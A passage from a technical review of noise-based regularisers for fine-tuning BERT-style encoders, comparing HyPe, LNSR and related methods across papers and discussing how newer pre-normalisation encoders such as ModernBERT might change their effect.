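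Dropout matters more. When Yuan and colleagues left dropout on, HyPe's gain was no longer distinguishable from chance. Hua and colleagues presumably left it on too, so the two papers may not disagree about noise. The 25-seed test is the more precise of the two and suggests that noise alone does little for BERT-large.

### Why HyPe's table cannot rank LNSR

In HyPe's comparison of methods, LNSR (78.85) scores just below plain fine-tuning (79.15), but Yuan and colleagues copied the LNSR scores from another comparison, which they said used similar settings, instead of running LNSR themselves.

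LNSR's paper reports MRPC as the average of accuracy and F1, while HyPe's reports F1 alone, which is usually higher. In the RAPT team's plain BERT-base runs, accuracy was 86.9 and F1 was 90.7, so F1 was 1.9 points above the average of the two. Adding 1.9 points to LNSR's MRPC score would raise its four-task average by about 0.5 points, putting it just above plain fine-tuning.

The baselines differ too. Plain fine-tuning, without any added noise, averages 76.9 in LNSR's paper and 79.15 in HyPe's, a difference of more than 2 points. Over their own baselines, LNSR gains 1.9 points (1.7 with the higher CoLA baseline) and HyPe gains 1.6. LNSR's larger gain doesn't show that it is better, because a weaker baseline leaves more room to improve.

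The problem isn't limited to these two papers. All of the following are average RTE scores for BERT-large with no regulariser under test.

| Source | Passes | Batch size | Correction | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosbach and colleagues, old recipe | 3 | 16 | No | 50.9 |
| Mosbach and colleagues, new recipe | 20 | 16 | Yes | 67.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 32 | Yes | 69.5 |
| Hua and colleagues | 3 | 32 | No, as stated | 70.1 |
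| Yuan and colleagues | 3 | 16 | Not stated | 72.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, longer training | Tuned | 32 | Yes | 72.3 |

Even without the first row, the scores span 5 points, which is more than the gain on RTE from either LNSR (3.2 points) or HyPe (2.1). Moving a score from one paper's table to another can therefore easily reverse a ranking.

### No tests on newer encoders

There appear to be no published tests of SMART, R3F, LNSR, RAPT or HyPe on encoders released since late 2024, such as ModernBERT, NeoBERT and EuroBERT. Recent work has applied related methods to older encoders or in other settings.

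*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a formal-logic competition entry built on mDeBERTa-v3, an older multilingual encoder. Its developers tried FreeLB, which trains on worst-case changes to the embeddings. The FreeLB version scored 57.53, the same as a version that used a KL-divergence term instead. They chose the KL version for their larger model because it trains faster. The two versions also differed in another loss term, so this is not a clean comparison.

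*Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) adds worst-case embedding noise to methods that train only a small share of a model's weights, such as LoRA. With little training data and noisy test text, the reported gains are much larger than for full fine-tuning. The benefit of the noise therefore depends on the rest of the training method, as it did for BERT.

The older results may not carry over, because the architecture has changed. *NeoBERT* (2025) reports that BERT and RoBERTa apply layer normalisation after each attention or feed-forward sublayer, while ModernBERT and NeoBERT apply it before. In the newer design, each sublayer adds its output to a running sum that isn't rescaled between layers, so hidden states can grow with depth. ModernBERT-base has 22 layers and therefore 44 sublayers. If each sublayer added a vector as long as the original state and orthogonal to the running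 sum, the final state would be $\sqrt{45}\approx6.7$ times as long as the original.

Relative to the state, noise of a fixed size, as in HyPe and RAPT, would then be 6.7 times weaker near the top than near the bottom. In LNSR, by contrast, if the drift stayed at 5% of the state's length, its squared distance would be 45 times as large at the top as at the bottom, and the upper layers would dominate the penalty.

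The failed runs behind some of the largest gains may also be less common in newer encoders. Mosbach and colleagues found vanishing gradients in BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, all of which normalise after each part. If ModernBERT rarely fails in this way, a regulariser has less room to improve accuracy by preventing failed runs. A useful test would be to train ModernBERT with the correction, enough updates and at least 20 seeds, then repeat the runs with each regulariser and with the noise set to zero.
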